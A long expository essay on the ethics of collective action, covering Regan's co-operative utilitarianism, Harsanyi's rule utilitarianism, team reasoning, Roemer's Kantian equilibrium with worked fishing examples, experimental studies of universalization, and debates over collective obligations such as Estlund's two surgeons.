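| First parent helps her own child | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |
| First parent helps the other's child | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

The first parent's child gets 2 more if she helps him, whatever the second parent does. The same is true of the second parent and her child. If each ought to do what is best for her own child, both will help their own, and each child will get 2 when he could have had 3.

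Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if it is certain that, when everyone successfully follows it, they thereby cause the aims it gives each of them to be worse achieved than if nobody had successfully followed it. Adams (1989) quotes this definition alongside one for theories that are indirectly self-defeating for an individual, where a person achieves her aims less well because she tries to achieve them. For example, someone might spoil a friendship by constantly calculating how to get the most out of it. The parents' problem is different, because each does exactly what her duty requires and her child is still worse off.

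By this definition, act utilitarianism is not self-defeating in the button case. If neither Whiff nor Poof satisfied it, one would press, the other would not, and the result would be 0. When both satisfy it, the result is at least 6. Act utilitarianism permits the worse of two results but does not require it, as the parents' morality does. Two utilitarian parents would avoid this problem, because each would count both children equally and choose the benefit worth 3.

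Parfit proposed revising common-sense morality for cases where following it would be directly collectively self-defeating. In these cases, everyone should ideally do what will cause the aims of each to be better achieved, so each parent should help the other's child. "Ideally" here assumes that everyone will try and succeed. In practice, what a parent should do also depends on whether enough others will do their part. If too few do, she may sacrifice her child's interests without getting anything for him in return.

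The proposal is hardest to resist for someone who thinks moral principles are those people would choose for everyone to follow, because no parent would choose principles that leave her own child worse off. A deontologist who rejects that picture may say that a parent's duty is to look after her child, not to ensure that he gets as much as possible by whatever means. This is a good answer for a duty such as not lying, which does not seem to be a duty to achieve anything. But the main point of parental duties is surely the children's welfare, and a parent who cares about that has a reason to regret following the unrevised rule.

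### When no single contribution seems to matter

In larger groups, a person may doubt that her own act has any effect. Things would be much better if most people cut their emissions or stopped buying factory-farmed meat, but one person doing so seems to make no difference. Julia Nefsky calls this the problem of collective harm.

Some utilitarians, including Singer, have suggested crediting each participant with an equal share of what the group achieves. Regan shows that following this rule can lead to the worse choice. Suppose that any 60 out of 100 people can produce a joint benefit, and that each person who stays out can produce a separate benefit of 1. If the joint benefit is worth 110 and 99 people are already taking part, the last person's share would be 1.1. Under the rule she should join, although she would add nothing and lose the 1 she could have produced. If the joint benefit is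 worth 50 and exactly 59 people are taking part, her share would be 50/60, or about 0.83. Under the rule she should stay out and produce 1, although joining would have secured the full 50.

Shelly Kagan considered only the effects of the single act in "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), but he calculated their expected value. Buying one chicken will almost certainly not change how many chickens farmers raise. Yet there must be thresholds, so that roughly every *T*th purchase triggers an order for another *T* birds. A shopper who doesn't know where the thresholds are has a 1 in *T* chance of causing the suffering of *T* birds, and (1/*T*) × *T* = 1. The expected harm of her purchase is therefore the suffering of one bird, whether *T* is 25 or 25,000.

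Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, denies that the expected effect of a purchase is generally close to the average effect. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour buys the rest for fuel. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On average he prints more than one shirt for every shirt he sells. But the chance that any one customer makes the 18,001st purchase is practically zero, and so is the expected effect of buying a shirt. Budolfson argues that meat supply chains contain similar buffers. For instance, ranchers facing a bad market may feed their cattle less instead of raising fewer.

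Hedden answers that buffers move the thresholds further apart without removing them, and that crossing a distant threshold will generally have a larger effect. Some ranchers may eventually leave the business because of lower profits, even if nothing changes this year. He also points out that we are given the sales record and the exact threshold in the example, whereas even industry experts don't know these things about the world's chickens. Voters are often better informed, because they can see from polls roughly how close an election is. Hedden therefore accepts that consequentialism will not always require people to vote.

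This is a fairly strong defence of Kagan's conclusion about shoppers, but it makes their duty depend on their ignorance. Hedden himself says that the expected effect of a single act will usually shrink as a person learns more about the thresholds and what others will do. If a meat company published its sales and thresholds, each customer might know that her purchase made no difference. By a consequentialist standard, the customers could then all act rightly while together keeping the company in business.

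Nefsky's 2011 reply to Kagan raised a different problem, that some cases may have no threshold. In Parfit's example of the harmless torturers, many people each flip a switch that slightly increases the current through a victim. He cannot feel the difference any one switch makes, but together they put him in agony. Kagan argued that the victim would say he was in no pain at the beginning and in pain at the end, so some switch must change his answer and therefore how he feels. Nefsky objected that people's reports of pain need not exactly match how the pain feels. She also imagined a committee dividing water between two poor communities with equal claims to it. A fair division need only be approximately even, so a few more drops for one side do not seem to make it less fair.

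Hedden has a simpler argument for thresholds. If each state of the victim were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first, but it plainly is not. At least one switch must therefore make the pain worse, even if the victim cannot tell which. Hedden applies the same argument to fairness. If a series of divisions starts fair and each is exactly as fair as the one before, the final division must also be fair.

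He concedes that this does not work for every case. Suppose that each switch makes the pain slightly stronger but also changes it from burning to throbbing or back again, and that the two kinds cannot be compared precisely. Perhaps no state is then worse than the one before it, although the last is far worse than the first. Hedden's solution uses each torturer's uncertainty about how many of the others will flip their switches. Suppose one of 100 torturers thinks every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Whether or not he flips his own switch, every total from 1 to 99 has a probability of 1 in 100. The only difference is that flipping it gives a 1 in 100 chance that the total is 100, while not flipping it gives the same chance that the total is 0. Since 0 is much better than 100, he should not flip it.

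The argument relies on a disputed rule for choosing between options whose results are hard to compare. Miriam Schoenfield defends a rival rule that would let him flip the switch, because he knows that flipping it cannot lead to a worse result than leaving it alone. He may flip it even under Hedden's preferred rule if he knows exactly how many others will.

Later writers disagree about whether to keep looking for an effect of the individual act. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that a solution must show how a person's choice can help to influence the outcome, and she rejects Wieland and van Oeveren's account, which relies on participation instead. *The psychological basis of collective action* (2020) proposes that each person has an obligation to form a certain kind of attitude, which would make it true that her act makes a difference.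 Like Regan's theory, this proposal requires more than an act. Baum (2025), in *Doing Wrong with Others*, argues for a multi-agent form of consequentialism.

### Talking, predicting and persuading

Real people are rarely as cut off from each other as Whiff and Poof. They can talk, learn what others are likely to do, and try to change it. An individualist may therefore think these failures show only that somebody neglected an ordinary duty to communicate, find out, or persuade.

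Suppose that Whiff and Poof can talk beforehand and agree to press. If Poof keeps the agreement, Whiff should keep it, and if Poof breaks it, Whiff should break it too. Act utilitarianism is still compatible with either outcome, whether they both keep the agreement or both break it. D. H. Hodgson had claimed that act utilitarians could not make use of agreements at all. Regan claims only that being act utilitarians does not guarantee that an agreement will change what they expect of each other. If everyone in a society ignored agreements, keeping one would do no good, so nobody would violate act utilitarianism by ignoring them.

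The two doctors live in a society where people usually mean what they say, and neither has any reason to mislead the other, so a phone call will almost certainly solve their problem. Regan would not deny this, since he says his main concern is with theory rather than practice.

Talking helps the two parents less, because each can still do better for her own child by breaking whatever they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in which two soldiers can hold a mountain pass if both stay at their mortars, but each is better off fleeing, whatever the other does. A promise to stay is therefore not credible by itself. In her view, a commitment to keeping promises and punishing people who break them would hold the soldiers at their posts. Common-sense morality already includes a duty to keep promises. Parents who can exchange promises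 may therefore escape their dilemma, provided that the promise outweighs what each owes her child, but millions of shoppers cannot exchange promises.

Better beliefs about others help less than one might expect. If Whiff thinks Poof equally likely to press or not, pressing has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and not pressing has 0.5 × 6 = 3, so he will press. If Poof reasons in the same way, they get 10. But this result depends on the particular payoffs. Regan changes one of them, so that Whiff pressing alone yields 5 instead of 0. At equal odds Whiff should still press, by 7.5 to 3, but Poof should not, by 5.5 to 5, so Whiff presses alone and they get 5.

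With the original numbers, Whiff should press only if he thinks the chance that Poof will press is above 6/16, or 37.5 per cent. If each puts the other's chance of pressing below that, neither will press, and their doubts will prove correct. Accurate beliefs can therefore keep people at the worse result. The parents' beliefs about each other make no difference, since helping one's own child is better for that child in every case. As Hedden accepts, more knowledge will usually weaken the shopper's case for abstaining.

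Act utilitarianism already includes a duty to influence others where that would do good, because the consequences of an act include other people's responses to it. If Whiff could press first while Poof watched, Whiff ought to press, and Poof ought then to follow. When they choose separately, neither can influence the other. Regan therefore objects to Whiff reasoning that Poof will do what is right whatever Whiff does, so if Whiff presses, Poof will too. This reasoning treats Poof's choice as depending on Whiff's, and if Poof reasoned in the same way, each choice would have to determine the other.

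Gerald Barnes's example of an uprising, as Regan elaborates it, shows the limits of influence in a large group. A thousand people live under a dictator. He will fall if 500 of them rise up at once, but his police will kill anyone who tries to organise a revolt or takes part in a smaller one. Jan Narveson suggested that somebody should start the uprising by running through the streets with a gun. That would be right if enough people were ready to follow. But if everyone else were too frightened to join in, anyone who ran out would die. In that case, staying at home is right for each person by the act-utilitarian standard, and the dictator remains in power.

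## Asking what "we" should do

Whiff and Poof can both leave their buttons alone and still comply with act utilitarianism, because each asks only what he should do given the other's choice. Each could instead start by asking what the two of them should do together. Several theorists have developed formal models of this collective reasoning that are precise enough to apply to the buttons. Donald Regan offered his as a moral theory, and economists devised the others: John Harsanyi's version of rule utilitarianism, the theory of team reasoning, and John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium. Anyone using one of these models has to know who belongs to "we", what to do when some people will not cooperate, and why an individual should reason in this way at all.

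### Looking for willing partners

The basic idea of Regan's co-operative utilitarianism is that each agent should find out who else is willing and able to help produce the best consequences, then do his part in the best plan for that group. The procedure has five steps:

1. Be ready to join in an attempt to produce the best consequences.
2. Work out who is available as a partner. A partner must also be willing, understand the situation, and correctly recognise the other partners.
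3. Find out how everyone else is behaving, or is disposed to behave.
4. Work out the best plan for the partners, given what the others will do.
5. Do one's own part in that plan.

If Poof is willing and well informed, Whiff counts him as a partner and they both press, which yields a value of 10. They don't need to have talked first. If Poof refuses, Whiff is in a group of one, and his best plan is not to press, which yields 6. Regan calls this "co-operating with the empty class", and it amounts to following act utilitarianism. He compares it with Colin Strang's case of a lifeboat that needs a crew of two, where a lone volunteer can only stand ready.

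Doing the right act is not enough for cooperation in Regan's sense. Suppose Poof is selfish and presses only because he wrongly thinks pressing will benefit him. Whiff foresees this and presses too. They get 10, but they haven't cooperated, because Poof was not trying to achieve anything with Whiff.

The second step causes the most trouble. Roy Harrod had suggested something similar in his article "Utilitarianism Revised", and Jonathan Harrison dismissed it as circular or self-contradictory. Whether Poof is a partner depends on whether he recognises Whiff as one, which depends on whether he thinks Whiff recognises him, and so on without end. Regan replies that partners need only the first few of these beliefs, as long as any further ones they hold are true. For example, two people can carry a sofa downstairs together with very few such beliefs.

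It would be worse if both were willing but each took the other for a shirker. Under the wording of the second step, a person who does not recognise the other as a partner is not a partner, so each seems right to rule the other out. They would get 6 while apparently doing everything the theory requires. Regan saw this problem and spent two more chapters refining the procedure to fix it. If he succeeded, then whenever two willing and informed people both leave their buttons alone, at least one of them has failed to satisfy the theory, perhaps only through an honest mistake about what the other was thinking.

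### One strategy for all utilitarians

Harsanyi avoided the search for partners by changing what each person chooses. His act utilitarian tries to maximise total utility while treating everyone else's strategy as fixed, whereas his rule utilitarian assumes that all utilitarians will use the same strategy. He saw this as a matter of decision theory as much as of ethics, and in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (1977) he compares the moral rules of utilitarianism to the theorems of decision theory and game theory.

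Whiff therefore compares strategies that he and Poof might share. If both press, they get 10, and if neither does, they get 6. They could also each press with some probability *p*, for an expected value of 10*p*² + 6(1 − *p*)², but this is highest when *p* is 1, so Whiff presses. If he knows that Poof is not a utilitarian and won't press, he treats Poof's behaviour as a fact about the world and doesn't press either.

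Here "we" means everyone who accepts the theory. This definition is simpler than Regan's test but less accurate, because it excludes a non-utilitarian Poof who would gladly help and includes a utilitarian Poof who has misread the numbers. Although Harsanyi's assumption resembles the reasoning Regan rejected, in which Whiff infers from his own choice to press that Poof will press too, it does not require either choice to influence the other. Two pupils who solve the same equation correctly get the same answer without copying. The assumption is reasonable if both people use the method and the method has only one answer.

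### Reasoning as a team

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory of team reasoning separately. Gold writes in *Team Reasoning* that they were responding to games with a seemingly rational solution that orthodox game theory cannot explain. In one of these, Hi-Lo, two players each choose "high" or "low". They do well if both choose high, less well if both choose low, and badly if they differ. The two buttons are a game of Hi-Lo. A theory that tells each player to make the best reply to the other's choice cannot single out high, just as act utilitarianism could not single out pressing.

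*What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes Bacharach's definition of the idea. Someone who reasons in this way first asks which of the joint plans open to her team is best, and then carries out her own share of that plan. For Whiff and Poof, the best plan is for both to press. In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden distinguish team reasoning from altruism. An altruist takes account of other people but still acts on her own preferences. Making Whiff and Poof more altruistic would achieve nothing, because they already want the same outcome.

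Gold and Sugden count Regan among those who proposed forms of this idea. But the partners in his theory aim at the best consequences for everyone, whereas a team may have any aim, and even a gang of burglars can use team reasoning. A moral theory that relies on team reasoning therefore needs an account of which teams people should join and what those teams may pursue.

Sugden holds that a team exists to the extent that its members take themselves to be members, which means that each reasons as a member of the team and has certain beliefs about whether the others do. In *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), he describes people who each endorse a principle of acting as a team member, on condition that they have assurance that the others endorse it too. The condition protects them from exploitation, but it might also leave everyone waiting for someone else. Sugden argues that people can have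 this assurance even if nobody is obliged to team reason. It might come from long experience of how others behave in such situations.

A team reasoner can also allow for doubt about whether the other person is reasoning as a team member. Suppose Whiff thinks there is a probability *q* that Poof is, and that otherwise Poof will leave his button alone. A plan for both to press is worth 10*q*. A plan for neither to press is worth 6 either way, so pressing is the better plan only if *q* is above 0.6.

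### Two fishers

Roemer's idea, introduced in 2010 and expanded in a 2019 book, can lead people who care only about their own results to cooperate. As *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) explains it, a player who considers changing her behaviour assumes that everyone else will change theirs in proportion. In a Kantian equilibrium, no player would want such a change. *Peer-to-Peer Network* (2023) formally defines a simpler version for games in which all the players are in the same position. Each player chooses the strategy that would be best for her if everyone chose it, so Whiff and Poof would both press.

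Suppose two fishers share a bay and choose efforts *e*₁ and *e*₂. Each earns her own effort multiplied by (12 − total effort), because the more they fish, the less each unit of effort brings in. If the second fisher's effort is *e*₂, the first does best with (12 − *e*₂)/2. When both choose this way, each makes an effort of 4 and earns 4 × (12 − 8) = 16. A Kantian fisher instead asks what effort *e* she would like them both to make. She would earn *e*(12 − 2*e*), which is highest at an effort of 3, where each earns 3 × 6 = 18.

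| Efforts | First fisher earns | Second fisher earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (each replies best to the other) | 16 | 16 |
| 3 and 3 (best common effort) | 18 | 18 |
| 3 and 4.5 (the second takes advantage) | 13.5 | 20.25 |
| 1 and 5 (unequal efforts, same total as 3 and 3) | 6 | 30 |

Two fishers who each tried to maximise their combined earnings would also arrive at a total effort of 6, but Roemer's fishers reach it without giving any weight to each other's earnings. Pure self-sacrifice could be much worse, because a fisher who cared only about the other's earnings would stay in port to leave her more fish, and if both did so, neither would earn anything.

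The last row of the table shows a weakness in the proportional version. Suppose the fishers start with efforts of 1 and 5. If both multiplied their efforts by the same factor *r*, the first would earn *r*(12 − 6*r*) and the second five times as much. Both amounts are highest when *r* is 1, so neither fisher wants a proportional change. This very unequal arrangement is therefore a Kantian equilibrium. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) also uses a fishing game to illustrate how Kantian equilibrium depends on the status quo.

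The result changes if "doing the same" means adding or subtracting the same amount of effort. The first fisher would like both to add 1, since at 2 and 6 she would earn 8 instead of 6. The second would like both to subtract 1, since at 0 and 4 she would earn 32 instead of 30. They both want no change only when both efforts are 3. So the first fisher does better if "the same" means equal amounts, while the second does better if it means equal proportions. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) finds a similar conflict between two people who contribute to a public good and have identical preferences but different initial wealth. Redistributing wealth beforehand can remove one of the barriers it identifies. But someone must decide on the redistribution, and asking "what if everyone did the same?" can't help with that decision until people agree on what counts as the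 same.

### When only one person should press

Now suppose that the two buttons produce a value of 10 if exactly one person presses, and 0 otherwise. If Whiff and Poof must make the same choice, they get 0 either way. If each independently presses with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one does is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is never more than a half, so the expected value is at most 5. Randomising comes closer to the best outcome in Regan's variant, where both pressing yields 3, one pressing alone yields 4, and neither pressing yields 0. If each presses with probability 0.8, the expected value is 3.2 out of a possible 4.

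Team reasoners and Regan's partners can see that one of them should press. But there are two equally good plans, so neither person can tell whether he is the one who should press. They need something that distinguishes the two people, such as a custom that the older person presses. Harsanyi's rule utilitarians could use the same custom, because "press if you are the older" is a single strategy that gives the two people different acts. The common-strategy approach therefore fails only when the people cannot tell their positions apart.

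Chance can provide the distinction. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025), a review of psychological experiments, describes a game in which two players had to coordinate, without talking, on who would press a button. If they succeeded, they received unequal amounts of money. In some rounds, the roll of a coloured die gave them a tacit way to settle who should press it. This affected both what the players did and how onlookers judged them. Onlookers judged the same act less appropriate when it went against the die, and more appropriate when it followed the die, than when the die gave no guidance.

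In large groups, independent randomising can work well. In the uprising that needs 500 of 1,000 people, suppose each person joins with probability 0.6. About 600 will turn out, and the chance of fewer than 500 is negligible. The other 400 or so stay out of danger without anyone having to choose them.

### People who will not cooperate

A simple Kantian fisher makes an effort of 3 whatever the other does. If the other takes advantage and makes an effort of 4.5, the Kantian earns 13.5, less than the 16 she would have earned if neither had cooperated. With the original buttons, a simple Kantian Whiff would press even if the other player didn't, and get 0. A theory in which each person imagines everyone acting alike needs an addition for cases where they plainly won't.

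*A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* varies how many others a player imagines changing strategy with her. At one extreme she imagines nobody else changing, which is ordinary best-reply reasoning, and at the other she imagines everyone changing. The cases in between include coalitions whose members cooperate only with one another.

Even a coalition that allows for outsiders may leave its members worse off. If a third fisher joins the bay under the same rule for earnings, and each fisher chooses his best response to the other two, each makes an effort of 3 and earns 9. If two of them instead act as a team to maximise their joint earnings, while the third still chooses his best response, the team cuts its combined effort from 6 to 4 and the outsider increases his from 3 to 4. The outsider then earns 16, while the team members earn 8 each, less than the 9 they earned when acting separately.

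But total earnings have risen from 27 to 32. Partners who want the best consequences for everyone, as Regan's do, could accept this, but a team that cares only about its members could not. So what a group should do about outsiders depends on whose good it is pursuing.

### Why an individual should reason this way

Regan himself questions what his theory adds. If Whiff must know that Poof will press before he can count him as a partner, he already knows enough to follow act utilitarianism, which also requires him to press. The difference seems to be in how Whiff comes to expect Poof to press. Two people who each correctly expect the other not to press also satisfy act utilitarianism. Regan's theory requires each to be ready to cooperate and to look for a partner, and if both do this properly, they cannot end up with 6.

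This gives Whiff good grounds to reason as part of a group, because he and Poof want the same thing. The fishers' interests, however, conflict. A fisher who is sure that the other will make an effort of 3 can earn 20.25 by taking advantage, but only 18 by also making an effort of 3. Colman and Gold (2017), in *Team reasoning*, think that team reasoning offers a compelling explanation of why people cooperate in social dilemmas as well as in games like Hi-Lo, but this doesn't show that people should cooperate. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that it can be rational for someone who identifies with the group to choose the outcome that is best for all. They see large obstacles to showing that it is rational to identify with the group.

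A moral theorist does not have to show that cooperation serves the fisher's own interests. The theorist can say that she ought to identify with the other fisher because it would be unfair to profit from the other's restraint, or because restraint by both is better overall. This answer is reasonable, but it means that fairness or the general good explains her duty, and team reasoning only helps her work out what that duty requires.

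Evolution might explain why people have the habit, if cooperators tend to meet one another. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* draws on work showing that evolution can favour cooperation when this tendency is strong enough. Suppose some fishers in the bay, the cooperators, always make an effort of 3, while the others, the opportunists, recognise whom they are facing and choose the effort that earns them the most given the other's effort. Two cooperators earn 18 each and two opportunists earn 16 each, but when the types meet, the cooperator earns 13.5 and the opportunist 20.25. Cooperators therefore do better on average only if each type meets its own kind more than about 77 per cent of the time.

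### How people actually reason

Some people seem to judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested a more careful version of the question, which asks what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but it doesn't collapse when everyone feels free to become one, because few people want to.

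In the main story, 20 people on holiday fish in the same lake, and a new hook lets them catch many more fish. If fewer than three use it, there is no harm, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, none of the others want more fish. In the other, all 19 would like to use the hook but hold back to protect the lake. John's act has the same effects in both, yet 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable in the first version and only 44 per cent in the second.

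To test whether participants were just deferring to neighbours who seemed to disapprove of the hook, Levine and colleagues ran another experiment in which all the neighbours had committed to traditional fishing, whether or not the hook could endanger the fish. John's act was acceptable to 51 per cent of participants when widespread use of the hook would destroy the stock, compared with 93 per cent when it would do no damage. In a further variant, John ran a tour boat, a business that did not depend on fish, and wanted to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if too many people used it. Acceptance still fell from 71 to 42 per cent when the fishermen wanted the oil too. Participants apparently considered everyone's welfare, whereas Kant's borrower finds that his own plan would fail if everyone adopted it.

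This way of judging is far from universal. When Levine and colleagues gave each participant the hook story with six different numbers of interested people, 55 per cent always accepted John's act and 18 per cent never did. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly when that number passed the danger level. Among 180 children aged 4 to 11 who heard two similar stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite one. The researchers also excluded many adults who failed questions about the story, including 394 of 1,000 in the main experiment.

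The best joint plan would let two of the 20 holidaymakers use the hook, but the people who condemned John were not looking for that plan. Nothing identifies John as one of the two, and if all 20 allowed themselves to use the hook, the lake would have no fish left. Forbidding the hook to everyone forgoes some fish, but it is a reasonable precaution for people who have not arranged whose turn it is.

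Le Pargneux reports newer evidence from a study in which Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about jumping the line at a deli, a bathroom and an airport. Among the questions about consequences, the one about what would happen if this kind of line-jumping were always allowed was most strongly related to whether people found jumping the line acceptable.

Virtually everyone chooses high in the coordination game Hi-Lo, according to *Testing team reasoning*. Team reasoning predicts this, but so does a rival theory tested in *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games*. In that theory, each player chooses as if the other could foresee her choice and reply to it. Whiff would press because he would expect 10 from pressing and 6 from not pressing. He would not need to think of himself and Poof as a team.

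Experiments that change how strongly people feel part of a group are therefore more informative. In *Team reasoning* (2018), Lambsdorff, Giamattei and colleagues used the centipede game, in which two players take turns to pass or stop. Passing increases the total they can share, but each player can gain by stopping before the other does. They made a joint goal more obvious, in one treatment by describing the players as two footballers trying to score. Cooperation rose, and they got similar results in a beer garden during the 2014 World Cup. The football story may have made people think as a team, or made each player more confident that the other would pass.

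People may also ask what the group would agree to if its members could negotiate. Le Pargneux calls this virtual bargaining, and thinks it is unclear how far people imagine a negotiation. He and Fiery Cushman tested 12 situations in which one of two people had to do something unpleasant for both to benefit, such as two colleagues in a taxi deciding who should get out first. Participants' moral judgements favoured whoever had more bargaining power, which is the feature of bargaining theories of morality that Rawls and others found objectionable.

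Children feel early on that they owe something to a partner. In one of the studies Le Pargneux reviews, Ulrike Kachel and Michael Tomasello offered children a bribe to abandon a game they were playing with another child. Five-year-olds were less likely to accept if the two had committed to playing together, even if only implicitly. Tomasello and Jared Vasil also tested whether the word "we" alone would make young children feel more committed, by having puppets talk to them about what "we" were doing instead of what "you" were doing. The results were mixed, and Le Pargneux considers the evidence inconclusive.

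## Who has the duty when only a group can act

Team reasoning can help people work out the best thing to do together, but it does not show that they have a duty to do it. If nobody joins in and someone dies as a result, it may be hard to say whose duty went unmet. Some philosophers say that the people had a collective obligation, a duty that falls on several agents together and may not divide into a separate duty for each. This differs from a duty that many people have individually, such as keeping promises, which each person can fulfil alone. If four friends ought to get a piano upstairs, none of them can do it alone, and it isn't obvious what one of them must do if the other three don't help.

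Much of the debate has been about blame for what groups failed to do. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) point out in *The irreducibility of collective obligations* that a person or group is blameworthy only if they failed to meet an obligation, and that even then they may have an excuse.

### Strangers in a subway car

In her best-known example, from the 1970 paper "Can a Random Collection of Individuals be Morally Responsible?", Virginia Held describes five subway passengers who watch one person strangle another and do nothing. Held concluded that the five were responsible, as a collection, for not stopping the attack. She required that the right action be "obvious to the reasonable person" (quoted in CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass*, 2021). Strangers have no agreed way of choosing between plans, so one can expect them to act together only if they can all see what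 to do.

In another of Held's examples, the right action is less obvious. Three passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building with a badly bleeding leg. They do nothing because they can't decide what to do first or how to organise themselves. Held considered them responsible for failing to organise themselves so that they could decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* objects that the man needed a tourniquet, not a group to deliberate, and that one sensible person taking charge would have been enough. On this view, each of the three failed individually, and the group bears no further blame.

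The objection is convincing if one person could have tied the tourniquet, but it would fail if the man were under a beam that took three people to lift. Hans Bernhard Schmid makes a similar change to the subway case in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, where the attacker is obviously much stronger than any single passenger. A passenger who tackled him alone would only get hurt. In Joel Feinberg's example of a train robbery by Jesse James, a whole car of passengers could likewise overpower one armed man, but no individual is obliged to be a hero. Schmid thinks strangers can be to blame in such cases, whether or not they are organised, if they have the right practical knowledge of what they should be doing together.

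Even so, each passenger could shout "Let's grab him" and see who moves. Someone who denies that groups have duties can say that each ought to have done that. David Estlund's example of two surgeons makes this reply harder to give.

### The surgeons who go golfing

A patient will die, though not painfully, unless one surgeon, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Both surgeons know all this. In Estlund's version, from *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020), each is going golfing whether or not the other attends to the patient. The values below are only illustrative.

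| | Patch stitches | Patch goes golfing |
|---|---|---|
| Slice cuts | 10 (the patient lives) | 0 (he dies in agony) |
| Slice goes golfing | 1 (he dies after pointless stitches) | 2 (he dies without much pain) |

Since Patch won't be there, Slice would only torture the patient by cutting. Since Slice won't be there, Patch has no wound to close. Each therefore does the right thing by staying away, given what the other is doing. Yet many people think that the surgeons have wronged the patient. Estlund sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

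1. It is morally wrong if the patient is left to die.
2. If something is morally wrong, some agent had an obligation to act differently.
3. No agent in this case had an obligation to act differently.

Zofia Stemplowska has tried to dispel the puzzle by arguing that the surgeons could not have saved him. She compares them with two strangers in separate rooms, each with a thousand numbered buttons, who can save someone's life only by pressing buttons with the same number. If they choose at random, their chance of matching is one in a thousand, and nobody would say that they ought to have saved that person.

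In *Replies to critics* (2020), Estlund answers that the strangers don't know which button to press, while Slice knows where to cut and Patch knows where to stitch. If each surgeon tried to do her part, they would succeed. He also considers whether they could save the patient intentionally when each expects the other to stay away. Suppose two musicians in headphones each play their half of a duet, with only a slim hope that the other is playing too. If both are playing, it would be strange to say that they performed the duet by accident. This seems right, so the surgeons cannot claim that they were unable to save the patient. One of the three claims must therefore be rejected, and theories of collective obligation disagree about which.

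### Only organised groups

One answer is that a group can have a duty only if it is an agent in its own right. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit say that an agent has goals, has beliefs about the world or something like them, and can act on both. A hospital board can meet this description if it has procedures for reaching judgements, keeping them consistent and getting staff to carry them out. A simple majority vote on each question is not enough, because such votes can produce contradictory judgements. To be fit for moral responsibility, a group agent must also face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge its options by moral standards, and control which one it takes.

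Peter French reaches a similar view by distinguishing aggregates from conglomerates. A crowd at an accident is an aggregate, and any responsibility it has belongs to the people in it. A conglomerate such as a university has procedures for making decisions and admitting members, so it stays the same body when its members change. French holds that a conglomerate's responsibility does not automatically pass to its members.

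In *Group Duties* (2019), Stephanie Collins divides groups into three kinds. Collectives have a procedure for deciding as a group. Members of coalitions knowingly pursue a common goal but have no such procedure, like campaigners who have never formed an organisation. Combinations are all other groups, such as the people who happen to be in one subway car. Collins argues that only collectives have duties of their own. In coalitions and combinations, individuals have duties to respond to one another in ways that will bring about the needed result.

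The best argument for this position is that a duty needs someone who can recognise it and act on it. A hospital can learn that its rota leaves patients without a second surgeon, change the rota, and answer to a patient's family if it doesn't. Held's passengers have no way to consider a reason as a group. If Slice and Patch work for a hospital that should have made sure someone came, the third claim is false, and the hospital is the agent that failed.

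Critics doubt that even a hospital qualifies, because it has no mind. Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, agrees that groups cannot intend things in the sense that the usual idea of moral responsibility requires. But she argues that this idea is specifically Kantian, because it locates blame in an agent's free will, independent of anyone's practice of blaming. If we give up the Kantian idea, we can ask whether a group produces bad things and whether we can properly blame it for them. Her proposal suits blame better than duty, since people can blame a company afterwards without supposing it has a will, but telling it beforehand what it ought to do is pointless unless it can respond.

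The hardest case for the organised-groups view is two surgeons who don't belong to a hospital. On this view they are a mere combination, so no group has failed the patient. The view also seems to allow a group to escape its duties by dissolving. If a mountain-rescue club dissolves on the morning of an avalanche, its former members may be just as able to save people as they were the night before. Collins can say that each of them still has duties to the victims, but those are individual duties, and the surgeons' case casts doubt on whether individual duties are enough.

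### A duty that strangers hold together

Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *The limits of joint duties*, agrees that unstructured groups are not group agents, since they have no established decision procedure and no identity apart from their members. But she thinks the people in such a group may still be able to act jointly, and so can hold a duty jointly. The members hold the duty together, as two people share a marriage, without a separate group agent to bear it.

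This fits the subway case well. A passenger who asks only what she alone must do will find that tackling the attacker by herself is useless. If she starts from the idea that the five of them must stop him, she can see why she should catch the others' eyes, shout, and be ready to move. The joint duty explains these smaller duties, which would otherwise seem arbitrary.

Bill Wringe has argued that all of humanity could have a collective obligation, for example to end severe poverty, though humanity is not an agent. He says that an obligation has to be addressed to someone who can act on it, but that a group's obligation can be addressed to individuals. Schwenkenbecher disagrees, because billions of people who cannot act jointly cannot owe a joint action. Her restriction is sensible, because without it "we ought to" may mean only that it would be good if everyone did.

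The surgeons are a difficult case for this view even though there are only two of them. Suppose they have a joint duty to operate. Slice can reasonably say that she need not do her part if Patch won't do hers, and Patch can say the same. If both refuse, they have broken their joint duty although neither has broken a duty of her own.

Estlund accepts a conclusion like this and revises the second of his three claims. He proposes that there can be a "plural requirement", which is not an obligation on any agent. For the surgeons, it has three parts: if Slice cuts, Patch is obliged to stitch; if Patch stitches, Slice is obliged to cut; and it ought to be the case that Slice cuts and Patch stitches. The third part is essential because the surgeons satisfy the first two by golfing, just as Whiff and Poof satisfied act utilitarianism by both leaving their buttons alone.
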